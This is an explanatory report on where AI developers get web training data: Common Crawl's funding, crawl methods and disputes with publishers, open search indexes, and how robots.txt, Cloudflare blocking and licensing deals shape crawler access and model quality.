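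A model trained on unfiltered text would need a huge amount of computing to beat one trained on filtered text. From samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues projected that the full 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool would beat a filtered version at around 10^30 operations. They put the largest current pre-training runs at about 5 × 10^26, or 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. The projection extends their results to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and it covers only pre-training with one common type of model. The exact number is too uncertain to plan around, but the direction is plausible, because a company with more computing than good text has a reason to use worse text.

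Companies can also license data from outside the open web, which helps most when the seller has something a crawler can't reach, such as a publisher's paywalled archive. Data that is merely cleaner than the web may add little. When the DCLM researchers replaced a third of their filtered text with Wikipedia, books, academic papers, code and similar sources, a small model's average score fell from 31.1 to 29.5. But their tests were mostly about language, and they did add code and mathematics to their final model's training data.

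Reinforcement learning needs even less web text. In this form of post-training, a developer gives the model a problem, such as a bug in a program, and rewards the attempts that pass a check. The developer needs many problems whose answers software can check, and can write them, buy them or generate them with another model. A search company has no obvious advantage in obtaining them. But the model must already be able to solve some of the problems, and it gets that ability from pre-training. Reinforcement learning is also a poor way to teach a model facts, such as which gears fit an old bicycle.

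### Volume, freshness, languages and quality signals

Extra volume is probably worth little to most developers today, since they already discard nearly all the data they have. The pages that only Google has fetched are also likely to be more obscure, and a strict filter would remove most of them. If Mohri and colleagues are right, extra volume will become more valuable as computing power grows. The companies that benefit will be those with both a very large crawl and the means to train on all of it, and Google is the most obvious candidate.

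Freshness adds less to training than to search. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* used web text that was about six months old when the paper came out, and *Olmo 3* used text that was about a year old. Even a brand-new crawl would be out of date by the time anyone used the model, and grounding supplies recent facts. A fresh crawl does help a developer keep up with slower changes, such as new programming tools, but Common Crawl's regular releases meet much of that need.

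A private crawl may help most with languages that have few pages online. For English, a developer can throw away 98% of a crawl and still have trillions of tokens. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) collected only 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese, which differs from the much more common Brazilian kind, using 71 collections from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's national web archive. That is about 1% of the size of DCLM's English set. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

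In such a language, each additional good page is harder to replace, and Google has been looking for pages in every language for more than 25 years. A rival can use a national archive where one exists, as the Portuguese researchers did. It can also rely on its model to carry over what it learned in English, but this won't supply local knowledge that nobody has written about in English. Nobody has published a measurement of how many more usable pages Google has in any particular language.

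Google's quality signals would be difficult to copy exactly, but a developer can train a DCLM-style classifier in minutes on an ordinary processor. The classifier judges how a page is written, so it may accept a clear and confident page full of errors. Google's signals could help exclude such pages because Google has other evidence about whether a site is trustworthy. Mohri and colleagues looked for factual errors by searching Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and having a language model check them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. False pages may be more common on subjects where someone profits from them, such as miracle cures. On those subjects, Google's long experience of fighting spam could give it cleaner training text than a rival can easily make.

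## Common Crawl and other open crawls

A developer without a search engine usually starts from Common Crawl, the free archive behind DCLM, Olmo 3 and many other open training sets. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007. He had joined Google in 2003, when it bought his advertising company, Applied Semantics. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, quotes an interview in which Elbaz said that "the data moat is an incredible advantage that Google has" and that he feared Google could become a monopoly of innovation. He was explaining why he started another company, which sold location data, but Baack sees the same idea behind Common Crawl.

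### Money and hosting

Common Crawl had three employees when Baack studied it in 2023, and it has about 18 now. The Elbaz Family Foundation gave it $75,000 in 2020 and $500,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which draws on US tax filings. Common Crawl's total revenue in 2024 was about $1.5 million.

Those filings cover grants from foundations but not gifts from companies. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Rich Skrenta, its executive director, replied that AI companies' donations are a small fraction of operating needs and that no donor controls what the organisation collects, publishes or removes (Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*). If The Atlantic's figures are right, the two gifts together matched what the Elbaz foundation gave that year, so Skrenta's claim that the fraction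 is small is hard to accept for 2023 unless he was also counting donated storage.

Amazon has hosted Common Crawl's archive free of charge since 2012, and the archive now exceeds 10 pebibytes. At the two cents per gigabyte per month used earlier for Google's index, storing it would cost about $2.7 million a year, excluding the cost of serving downloads. That is well above Common Crawl's revenue, so the archive relies heavily on Amazon, even though it is meant to reduce dependence on big technology companies.

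Anyone may download the data for free under Common Crawl's terms of use. But Common Crawl doesn't own the pages and can't grant permission on their authors' behalf. It relies on fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without consent. Baack reports that this is one reason it mostly keeps each page's code without the images and never copies a whole site.

### How it chooses pages

Common Crawl (2025) puts the number of pages it could visit at over a trillion. It fetches about 2 billion a month, so the choice of pages matters a great deal. The crawler ranks websites by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links it takes to reach a site from the rest of the web:

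*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*y*, *x*)

The sum runs over every other site *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the number of links on the shortest path from *y* to *x*. If three cycling clubs link to the Paris bicycle shop, and four more sites link to the clubs but not to the shop, the shop scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. PageRank gives more weight to a link from an important site. Common Crawl's engineers prefer harmonic centrality because it is harder for spammers to manipulate, according to slides by its main crawl engineer (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*).

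A site's rank then sets its quota. In 2022 the quota was up to 35 million addresses for a top domain and 1,000 for one near the bottom of the ranking or new to the crawler. In a reply to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on the project's mailing list, Nagel confirmed that only the method's weights and thresholds had changed. New addresses come from links in the previous crawl, from sitemaps and from a quick crawl of home pages. Nagel (2022) explained in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* that Common Crawl drops any address it has not come across for 13 months.

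Politeness also limits how many pages the crawler can collect from each host, meaning a single named server such as blog.example.com. In 2023 the crawler waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host, which allowed at most about 242,000 requests per host over a 14-day crawl. The quota was lower, at 150,000, so a single release can't include every article from a newspaper with several million on one host.

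The selection also favours English. The crawler runs from a data centre in Virginia and asks for English pages first, so an online shop with French and English versions may send it the English one. In 2022 about 47% of the pages were in English, 5.6% in German and 4.5% in French. In *CC as % of the web?* (Allison, 2025), Skrenta says the crawl skims "some useful cream" off the top and is "by no means comprehensive". He says he would like to crawl deeper, but that aggressive crawling tends to lead to endless unhelpful content.

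### What a monthly release contains

The November 2026 release holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, fetched between 6 and 19 November, and 767.9 million of the addresses were new to the archive. Common Crawl supplies the full pages in 100,000 files, along with smaller sets containing only the links and descriptions (14 tebibytes) or only the plain text (6 tebibytes). Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the text would take about 15 hours to download and the full pages about nine days. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, now offers a copy that lets people query the list of addresses from a laptop without downloading the pages.

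The releases have been getting smaller. Nagel's slides describe a normal crawl in early 2023 as 3 billion pages from 45 million hosts. Common Crawl's *November 2024 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2024) reports 2.68 billion pages, which is 22% more than the latest release contains. Sizes also vary from month to month, as Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) show.

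| Release | Pages | Hosts | New addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2.68 billion | 47.5 million | 1 billion |
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 47 million | 747 million |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 45.2 million | 636 million |
| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 41.2 million | 768 million |

Part of the decline may be deliberate. Common Crawl sets a maximum size for each crawl and adjusts the minimum ranking a site needs to reach that size. In 2023 its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would contain more junk. The releases would also shrink if more websites refused the crawler, and the totals alone don't show how much each cause contributed. Common Crawl still advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month on its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, but that figure is now too high.

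Common Crawl's releases overlap because its crawler keeps returning to well-connected sites, so combining them helps less than their number suggests. By early 2023, Common Crawl had made 240 billion captures of 70 billion different addresses, an average of 3.4 each.

### Its place in AI training

For most of its history, Common Crawl mainly served academic researchers. In 2019 Google filtered one monthly release to make C4, the text it used to train its T5 models, and in 2020 OpenAI used a larger selection for GPT-3. Baack writes that Common Crawl made up more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that The New York Times put the figure at 60% in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

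OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 lists 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl in a collection of about 499 billion, or 82%. But OpenAI drew more heavily on the smaller sources it considered better, such as Wikipedia, so Common Crawl supplied only 60% of the text used in training.

Baack checked 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 (64%) had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true share was probably higher, because some developers disclosed too little to tell. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2022, included Common Crawl partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

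Common Crawl still displays the 64% on its website, but the figure describes a period that ended three years ago. Developers who publish their data, such as those behind Olmo 3 and JoyAI-LLM Flash, continue to rely on the archive. Frontier companies don't disclose how much of it they use. They now run their own crawlers, which can visit a site more often and go deeper into it, so the archive is probably a smaller part of their training text than it was of GPT-3's. It may still be their best source of older pages, since a company that began crawling in 2023 can't fetch a page that disappeared in 2015.

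### The dispute with publishers

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled articles and misleading publishers about it. Skrenta answered the same day that the crawler doesn't log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, because many news sites send every visitor the whole article along with a script that hides it from people who haven't subscribed. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running the script, so it gets the full text without logging in or needing a special method to get past the paywall.

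Common Crawl's handling of removal requests is harder to defend. In July 2024 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, asked it to remove members' articles. That December a lawyer for Common Crawl wrote that about 50% of the content was gone, and other publishers received messages saying 50%, 70% and then 80%, according to PPC Land. The Atlantic found that the articles were still in the archive, although the search tool on Common Crawl's website showed no captures for the sites concerned.

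Skrenta explained that Common Crawl can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it filters the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools. He denied that this was concealment. But if the files never change, it is unclear what the lawyer was counting in reporting that half of the content had been "removed". A publisher who read the lawyer's statement and then found nothing in the search tool would reasonably have concluded that the articles were gone.

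Common Crawl could remove the disputed pages by writing new versions of the files, but this would take a lot of work because it shuffles pages before storing them. If a newspaper had 150,000 pages scattered at random over a release's 100,000 files, about 78% of the files would contain at least one. Common Crawl would have to rewrite most of that release, update the list of where each page is stored, and repeat the job for every other release that included the newspaper. The obstacle is cost, which would be a serious burden for an organisation with 18 employees.

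In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a US trade body whose members include the Associated Press, The New York Times and Bloomberg, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports that the letter demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and delete what it already had. The trade body's lawyers were also examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removals amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter specifically. He had earlier told The Atlantic, "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet if you didn't want" it there.

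Digital Content Next also argued that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Common Crawl assumes the opposite, that it may copy a public page until the owner objects. In September 2025 it began publishing a registry of every legal request to opt out. The list now includes the BBC, The Guardian and Reuters, and one entry covers more than 900 news sites.

The registry lists who has objected but doesn't warn developers against using their material. A letter summarised in News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* asked for such a warning and for terms of use that forbid AI training on the archive. Common Crawl argued in a submission to a UK government consultation that whoever trains on the data should apply the opt-outs. This would benefit historians and linguists by keeping the archive whole, but it would protect publishers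 only if developers checked the registry. Baack found that most developers used filtered versions made by someone else, so they may never visit Common Crawl's website.

### What removal can achieve

Excluding a site from future crawls works well for a publisher whose most valuable articles are not yet published. Deleting old captures would also stop new developers from getting them at the source. Hiding them from the search tool achieves much less, because developers can download the files in bulk without using it.

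None of these steps affects existing copies. C4 came from a 2019 release, so deleting an article from Common Crawl today would leave it in C4 and in every private copy of C4. The publisher would have to find each holder and ask again. Developers also can't reliably remove one article's influence from a trained model without retraining it. Removal therefore limits future use, but payment for past use depends on the courts or a licence.

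### From an archive to a working index

Common Crawl's archive can't work as a search engine by itself. Its address list shows where the copy of the bicycle shop's page is stored, but only to someone who already knows the page's address. A search engine needs a list of the pages that contain each word, and a way to rank them.

Common Crawl's crawler is a version of Apache Nutch, an open-source program designed mainly to feed search engines. After saving pages, Nutch normally matches the text of links to the pages they point to, removes duplicates and indexes the words, but Common Crawl stops before these steps. It also publishes a map of the links between sites, with harmonic centrality and PageRank scores. A new search engine could use these as some of its ranking signals for free, but would still have to build a word index and pay to run it.

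The European project OpenWebSearch.eu set out to give away more of that work. Fourteen universities, computing centres and other organisations, including the physics laboratory CERN, began it in September 2022 with €8.5 million from the European Union. In June 2025 they opened a pilot of their Open Web Index, which holds on the order of a petabyte of web data. The index includes ready-made word lists in a format that several open search programs can load, so a university could take the pages in one language and build a specialised search engine without crawling the web.

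The pilot is mainly for researchers and developers, and its budget is too small for it to rival Google. The original plan spread €8.5 million over three years, which is less than €3 million a year and far below the likely cost of Neeva's engineers alone. A grant can pay to build an index once, but the index loses value within weeks if nobody pays to refresh it.

The search engines Qwant, in France, and Ecosia, in Germany, took a commercial approach. Both had relied heavily on Bing's results, and in November 2024 they announced an equally owned joint company, European Search Perspective. They did not disclose its budget but said it would be open to outside investors. In August 2025 the company's index, Staan, began supplying some results to Ecosia's users in France. The company also sells search to other businesses, including makers of AI products. Staan is independent of Google and Microsoft,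 but it isn't open in the way Common Crawl is, because customers buy results without receiving the underlying collection.

Ecosia and Qwant's venture has users, while the Open Web Index has few. When they announced it, Ecosia had about 20 million users and Qwant about 6 million. Their queries and clicks can help improve the index, though the numbers are tiny beside Google's. Starting with French was sensible, since an index for one language needs far fewer pages. Replacing Bing on long-tail queries will be harder for Staan, because small indexes are weakest there.

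### What an open crawl makes more equal

Common Crawl does most to equalise access to ordinary text for pre-training, especially older text. It mainly saves developers time and trouble, because fetching pages is cheap. In 2023 Common Crawl fetched 3 billion pages in two weeks with 20 small rented machines. Each machine fetched about 124 pages a second, close to the 100 assumed in the earlier estimate for an index of Google's size. A developer would find it much harder to buy an 18-year record of crawling without angry letters from website owners.

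Common Crawl's archive is far less useful to anyone who needs current pages. The oldest captures in the November release were already 17 days old when it came out, and they will be several weeks old before the next release replaces them. Common Crawl also runs a separate, continuously updated news crawl, which helps with headlines but not with bicycle prices or shop opening hours. For grounding, a chatbot maker would use the archive to find sites worth visiting and then send its own crawler. The archive also contains no click data, so it doesn't reduce Google's lead in query-and-click data.

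Computing power remains the largest inequality in training. If a chip carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens would cost about $150,000, which a university could afford. At the same rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current ones, would cost about $700 million. Developers with either budget can download the same pages for free. So can Google, which also has pages that no one else has.

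## Websites that block AI crawlers

Some website owners refuse access to Common Crawl's crawler, which may be one reason its releases have shrunk, and many also refuse the crawlers that AI companies run themselves. An owner can ask a crawler to stay away, have a network company block it, or charge its operator for each page. The method affects who loses access, because some crawlers ignore requests to stay away and small companies can't always pay what rich ones can.

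### Asking, blocking and charging

Site owners block AI crawlers by name in robots.txt, so an owner who blocked GPTBot in 2023 has to add an entry for each AI crawler that has appeared since. Blocking all crawlers also removes the site from search engines, unless the owner allows their crawlers by name. Liu and Savage (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools such as robots.txt, but the artists often lacked the technical knowledge or the control over their own sites to use them.

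Site owners can also use robots.txt to say little more than yes or no. *terms.txt* (2026) describes the file as "a preference signal being asked to do the work of a licensing system". Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of more than 20% of web domains, has proposed a more detailed vocabulary called Content Signals, which lets an owner add a line to robots.txt that allows or refuses search and AI training separately. In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced a further field for what a crawler may keep. "Immediate" means that it stores nothing, "reference" that it may index the page, quote an extract and link back, and "full" that it may summarise and reproduce the page. The bicycle shop in Paris could use these to allow search, refuse training and permit extracts with a link.

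Such signals are still requests, and few sites use them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found an older tag, which marks a page "noai", on less than 0.2% of the million most visited sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 569 start-up websites in October 2026 and found a Content Signals line on 26 of them.

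Blocking at the network level doesn't require the crawler owner's cooperation. A company such as Cloudflare receives each request before the website does. Its software can check the name the visiting program gives, compare the program's internet address with those the crawler's owner has published, and look for behaviour unlike a person's. If the site has blocked that crawler, the software returns an error instead of the page. This stops any crawler that identifies itself accurately, but works less well against programs that pose as human visitors, as the scrapers of Google's results do.

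On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default (Cloudflare, 2025). In practice, it began asking the owners of new domains whether to let them in (Computer Weekly, *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*). More than a million existing customers had already turned on a one-click block. A year later, Cloudflare split the control into separate settings for search, training, and agents that act for a user in real time. For new domains from 15 September 2026, it planned to block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads, reasoning that an owner who shows an ad wants a person to see it.

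Cloudflare also planned to block Googlebot, Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, which each collect pages for more than one purpose, on any site whose owner had chosen to block training. When the date came, it instead offered owners a way to disallow training and stay in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). Google and Apple honour such opt-outs, while support through robots.txt was still pending for Bing, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026). Site owners who use the opt-out must again trust the companies that run these crawlers to keep their promise not to train on the pages they collect.

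Cloudflare has also made it easier for site owners to signal that they refuse AI training. In August 2026, it began rewriting customers' robots.txt files to match the settings they choose on its website, and it made "no training" the default for ad-funded domains, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026). A growing number of refusals may therefore come from owners who never considered whether to refuse.

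A third option is to charge crawlers. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a scheme in which a site sets a price and picks the crawlers that must pay it. When one of these crawlers requests a page, the reply includes the price, which the crawler can accept in the header of its next request. The site then delivers the page and collects the money through a payment company.

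Even small prices add up for anyone who crawls widely. At a tenth of a cent a page, the 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 release would have cost $2.2 million, more than the organisation's revenue in 2024. The price per visit is also a poor measure of a page's value, as Conroy, writing for Cloudflare, concedes in *Making AI search smarter*. A crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and gain nothing. By Cloudflare's estimate, more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed.

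Cloudflare is now testing payment for the use of content instead. The search company Ceramic.ai pays participating publishers when their pages appear in its results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content on demand. Conroy gives no figures for what publishers have earned.

### When a refusal has legal force

In the United States, robots.txt on its own has little legal force. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt file, which he compared to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The same court allowed Reddit's case over SearchGuard, which does turn visitors away, to proceed past that stage. A US publisher that wants to use the law against bypassing access controls therefore has a reason to pay for a network block. It can also sue for ordinary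 copyright infringement whatever its robots.txt says, but US courts have not settled when training on copied text is fair use.

European law gives a refusal more effect. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Scientific research organisations may copy even if the owner has reserved the right, but a line in robots.txt can withdraw a commercial developer's permission. In December 2025, an appeal court in Hamburg held that a photo agency's refusal, written in plain English in its terms of use, was not machine-readable in 2021, when a non-profit copied one of the agency's pictures.

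The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to honouring other widely adopted machine-readable signals. They also agree not to bypass paywalls or similar barriers, not to crawl websites that courts or authorities have found to be persistent infringers, to limit infringing output from their models, and to name a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta did not, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, but the act still binds both companies.

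The code's commitments on crawling cover pages gathered for training. They don't clearly apply to a chatbot that fetches one page to answer one question, and they don't clearly require a developer to discard a page it copied before the owner objected.

### How many sites refuse, and which

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot, 9.5% Common Crawl's crawler and 9.1% Anthropic's ClaudeBot. 8.9% used Google-Extended, the name an owner lists to keep pages out of Gemini's training. Fewer blocked the programs that fetch pages for users, such as ChatGPT-User (6.5%). Only 4.0% blocked Googlebot, since doing so would also remove a site from Google Search.

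In most counts, websites block GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, perhaps because OpenAI announced it first and ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot. According to *terms.txt*, GPTBot is also the AI crawler that site owners most often allow by name, seemingly also because it is well known.

Blocking rates depend heavily on the kind of site. Zhao and Berman (2026) tracked 30 large newspaper sites in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, and about three-quarters of them blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Of the three groups compared here, the rate was lowest among the start-ups that Mehri and colleagues studied, which sell software and financial services to businesses. The 2026 sample of 11,100 landing pages in Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* had a rate between the two.

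| Sites | Crawler refused | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 large newspapers (Zhao and Berman) | Any from OpenAI | About 75% | From mid-2023 |
| 3,668 news outlets (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | GPTBot | 34.2% | 2025 |
| Thousand most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | GPTBot | 25.2% | 2025 |
| Top landing pages (Zyte) | Any AI crawler, by name | 12.7% | 2026 |
| Million most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | GPTBot | 10.6% | 2025 |
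| Shopping sites in that million (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | GPTBot | 4.0% | 2025 |
| 569 start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | Any of seven training crawlers | 3.2% | October 2026 |

Most of the gap probably exists because newspapers sell their text, while young software companies publish text so that customers will find them. Differences in counting would, if anything, have raised the start-ups' figure, because Mehri and colleagues counted a site if it refused any of seven crawlers on any of six common pages. For GPTBot alone, the figure is 11 sites, or 1.9%. Most of the start-ups (82%) didn't mention any AI crawler, and only three refused one that serves AI search. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they settled on their method before collecting the data.

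Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports that a further 27.2% of the sites in its sample block all bots with a general rule. It would be surprising if so many popular sites wanted no search traffic, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found only 4.0% refusing Googlebot.

 

Zyte may have counted general rules that close only part of a site, or sites that go on to admit search engines by name.

Counting sites also understates how much text is affected. *terms.txt* reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers spread from almost none to more than 5% of the tokens in several widely used training sets, and to more than a quarter of the tokens from the best-maintained domains. Robots.txt files also don't show network blocks. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports a 336% rise over one year in the number of sites that blocked or redirected AI bots, but TollBit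 sells publishers a paywall for bots, so its customers are not typical.

### Whether crawlers obey

The big companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two research groups that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the file. One group put test files on its own servers and watched which bots fetched and followed them. Mehri and colleagues note that this group saw compliance among bots of all kinds fall as the rules became stricter.

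TollBit's figures look much worse. It found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share, and Digiday reports that the figure reached 30% in the last quarter. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites, according to PPC Land. That figure covers one region and one type of bot, and counts fetchers instead of requests, so it doesn't show that disobedience halved.

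Much of the conflict comes from programs that fetch pages at a user's request, such as ChatGPT-User, which reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it in robots.txt. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its promise that this program would follow robots.txt, and Perplexity and Google take a similar position on their own user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Site owners can expect robots.txt to work fairly well against training crawlers from the largest Western AI companies, but they need a network block to stop live fetching.

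Neither kind of evidence captures disguised crawlers. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new websites that refused all bots, asked Perplexity about them, and received answers drawn from their pages. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler disguised as a Chrome browser. Perplexity denied this and said Cloudflare had misattributed another firm's traffic to it. A test like this can catch one company, but nobody can count the crawlers that pass as human visitors.

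### What blocking did to newspapers' traffic

A newspaper that blocks AI crawlers might gain readers who can no longer get its stories from a chatbot, or lose readers who would have discovered it there. Zhao and Berman tried to measure the net effect between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

They could not simply compare visits before and after a block, because news traffic was already falling. But newspapers began blocking in different weeks, so one that blocked in November could serve as a comparison for one that had blocked in August. The estimate, known as a staggered difference-in-differences, is

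effect = Δ ln(visits to sites that blocked) − Δ ln(visits to sites that had not yet blocked),

where Δ is the change since the week before the block. If visits to the blockers fell by 10% while visits to the others fell by 3%, the effect would be ln 0.90 − ln 0.97, or −0.075, a loss of about 7%.

Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a site blocking AI crawlers, with a confidence interval from just under 1% to 13%. A second traffic service and a panel of US households gave similar estimates, though both intervals included zero. The panel records only human visits, so the loss of bot traffic probably doesn't explain the fall. After about 20 weeks, the estimates were still negative but no longer statistically significant.

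Larger news sites seem to lose more traffic when they block AI crawlers. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the loss was about 7% for the 50 largest and 3% for the next 50, while the rest gained less than 2%. Only the 7% loss was close to statistically significant, and traffic estimates for small sites are poor, so it is unclear from the study whether a local paper loses any traffic by blocking.

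Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned newspapers less often once the papers blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The speed of the fall makes this hard to believe. A model already trained on a newspaper's articles wouldn't lose that information in six weeks, and chatbots sent news sites little traffic at the time. The researchers also assigned the blocks to random dates, and in two of three versions of this test, none of the 50 attempts produced as large a loss. That makes a chance result less likely, but only 24 of the 30 newspapers blocked crawlers, and something else may have affected the large ones in those weeks.

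Publishers also responded by changing their pages, which gained 68% more interactive elements and 50% more advertising and tracking components compared with retail sites. They did not publish text any faster, and a growing share of their job openings were editorial.

### What models lose

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with and without pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl, and removed every page that its site's robots.txt disallowed in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each version.

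Over ten tests of general knowledge, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the one trained without pages from sites that block AI crawlers averaged 42.8, a difference too small to be meaningful. A model trained without 1,158 news sites as well, as if the whole industry had opted out, averaged 42.6. However, the models trained without the blocked pages did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead them.

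Medicine was the clearest exception. A model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens was then trained further with medical sites that had refused crawlers added back. It scored 63.0 on questions from biomedical research, compared with 61.4 without those sites. Adding back news or science sites made no consistent difference.

Copying between sites helps explain why excluding those that block AI crawlers had so little effect. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Without the sites that blocked AI crawlers, the share was still 0.267%, about three-quarters as high, mainly because other sites had republished the newspaper's text.

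Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment tested the loss of particular pages, not an overall shortage of text. A model this small also can't memorise many rare facts, so losing the refused pages might hurt a frontier model more. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model with up to 70 billion parameters, was built on data filtered in the same retroactive way, which shows that a developer can honour opt-outs at a much larger scale. Its developers did not train a comparison model that included the refused pages, so the effect of excluding them at that size is unknown.

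Refusals might also change which views appear in a model's training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political position, 58.0% of neutral outlets refused it, 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 part of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was drawn, to 0.26% in the 2025 part, while the share of hyperpartisan text rose on both the left and the right.

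This is good evidence that the raw material is skewed, but weak evidence that chatbots are, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained no models. Other changes in the web or in Common Crawl's choice of pages could also have shifted the mix over the five years. They also found that the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Developers concerned about the balance can give more weight to the reliable outlets that remain, or pay for content from those that now block crawlers.

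### Whether blocking favours incumbents

Companies that crawled early have copies of pages that newcomers can no longer fetch. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl access to those pages. Their figure is higher than the 8% in Fan and colleagues' study partly because they sampled only popular sites and checked seven months later.

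The head start is small, though, for text that Common Crawl captured before websites blocked crawlers, as long as the old releases stay public. If Fan and colleagues' results hold for larger models, a newcomer without the blocked pages loses little general knowledge anyway.

Licences are a more serious barrier. The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers in 2025 while refusing others by name, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. The reported prices are high:

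- In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year.
- In May 2024, News Corp licensed its newspapers to OpenAI for more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services, according to its own Wall Street Journal.
- The same month, the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith made a deal with OpenAI worth at least $16 million a year.
- In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

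Together these four deals cost about $150 million a year. A frontier company can afford that, since it is roughly a fifth of the earlier estimate for one of the largest training runs, but it is a hundred times Common Crawl's revenue. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Cloudflare counted more than 50 major agreements between publishers and AI companies in the year to July 2026.

In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) warn that exclusive deals and defensive blocking may suit large developers and large rights holders while shutting out everyone else. They work for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, two groups that campaign for open access to information. Cloudflare's network blocks unverified bots by default, so a new search engine needs one company's approval to reach a large part of the web. Lee and Becker say Cloudflare is making its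 approval process more open.

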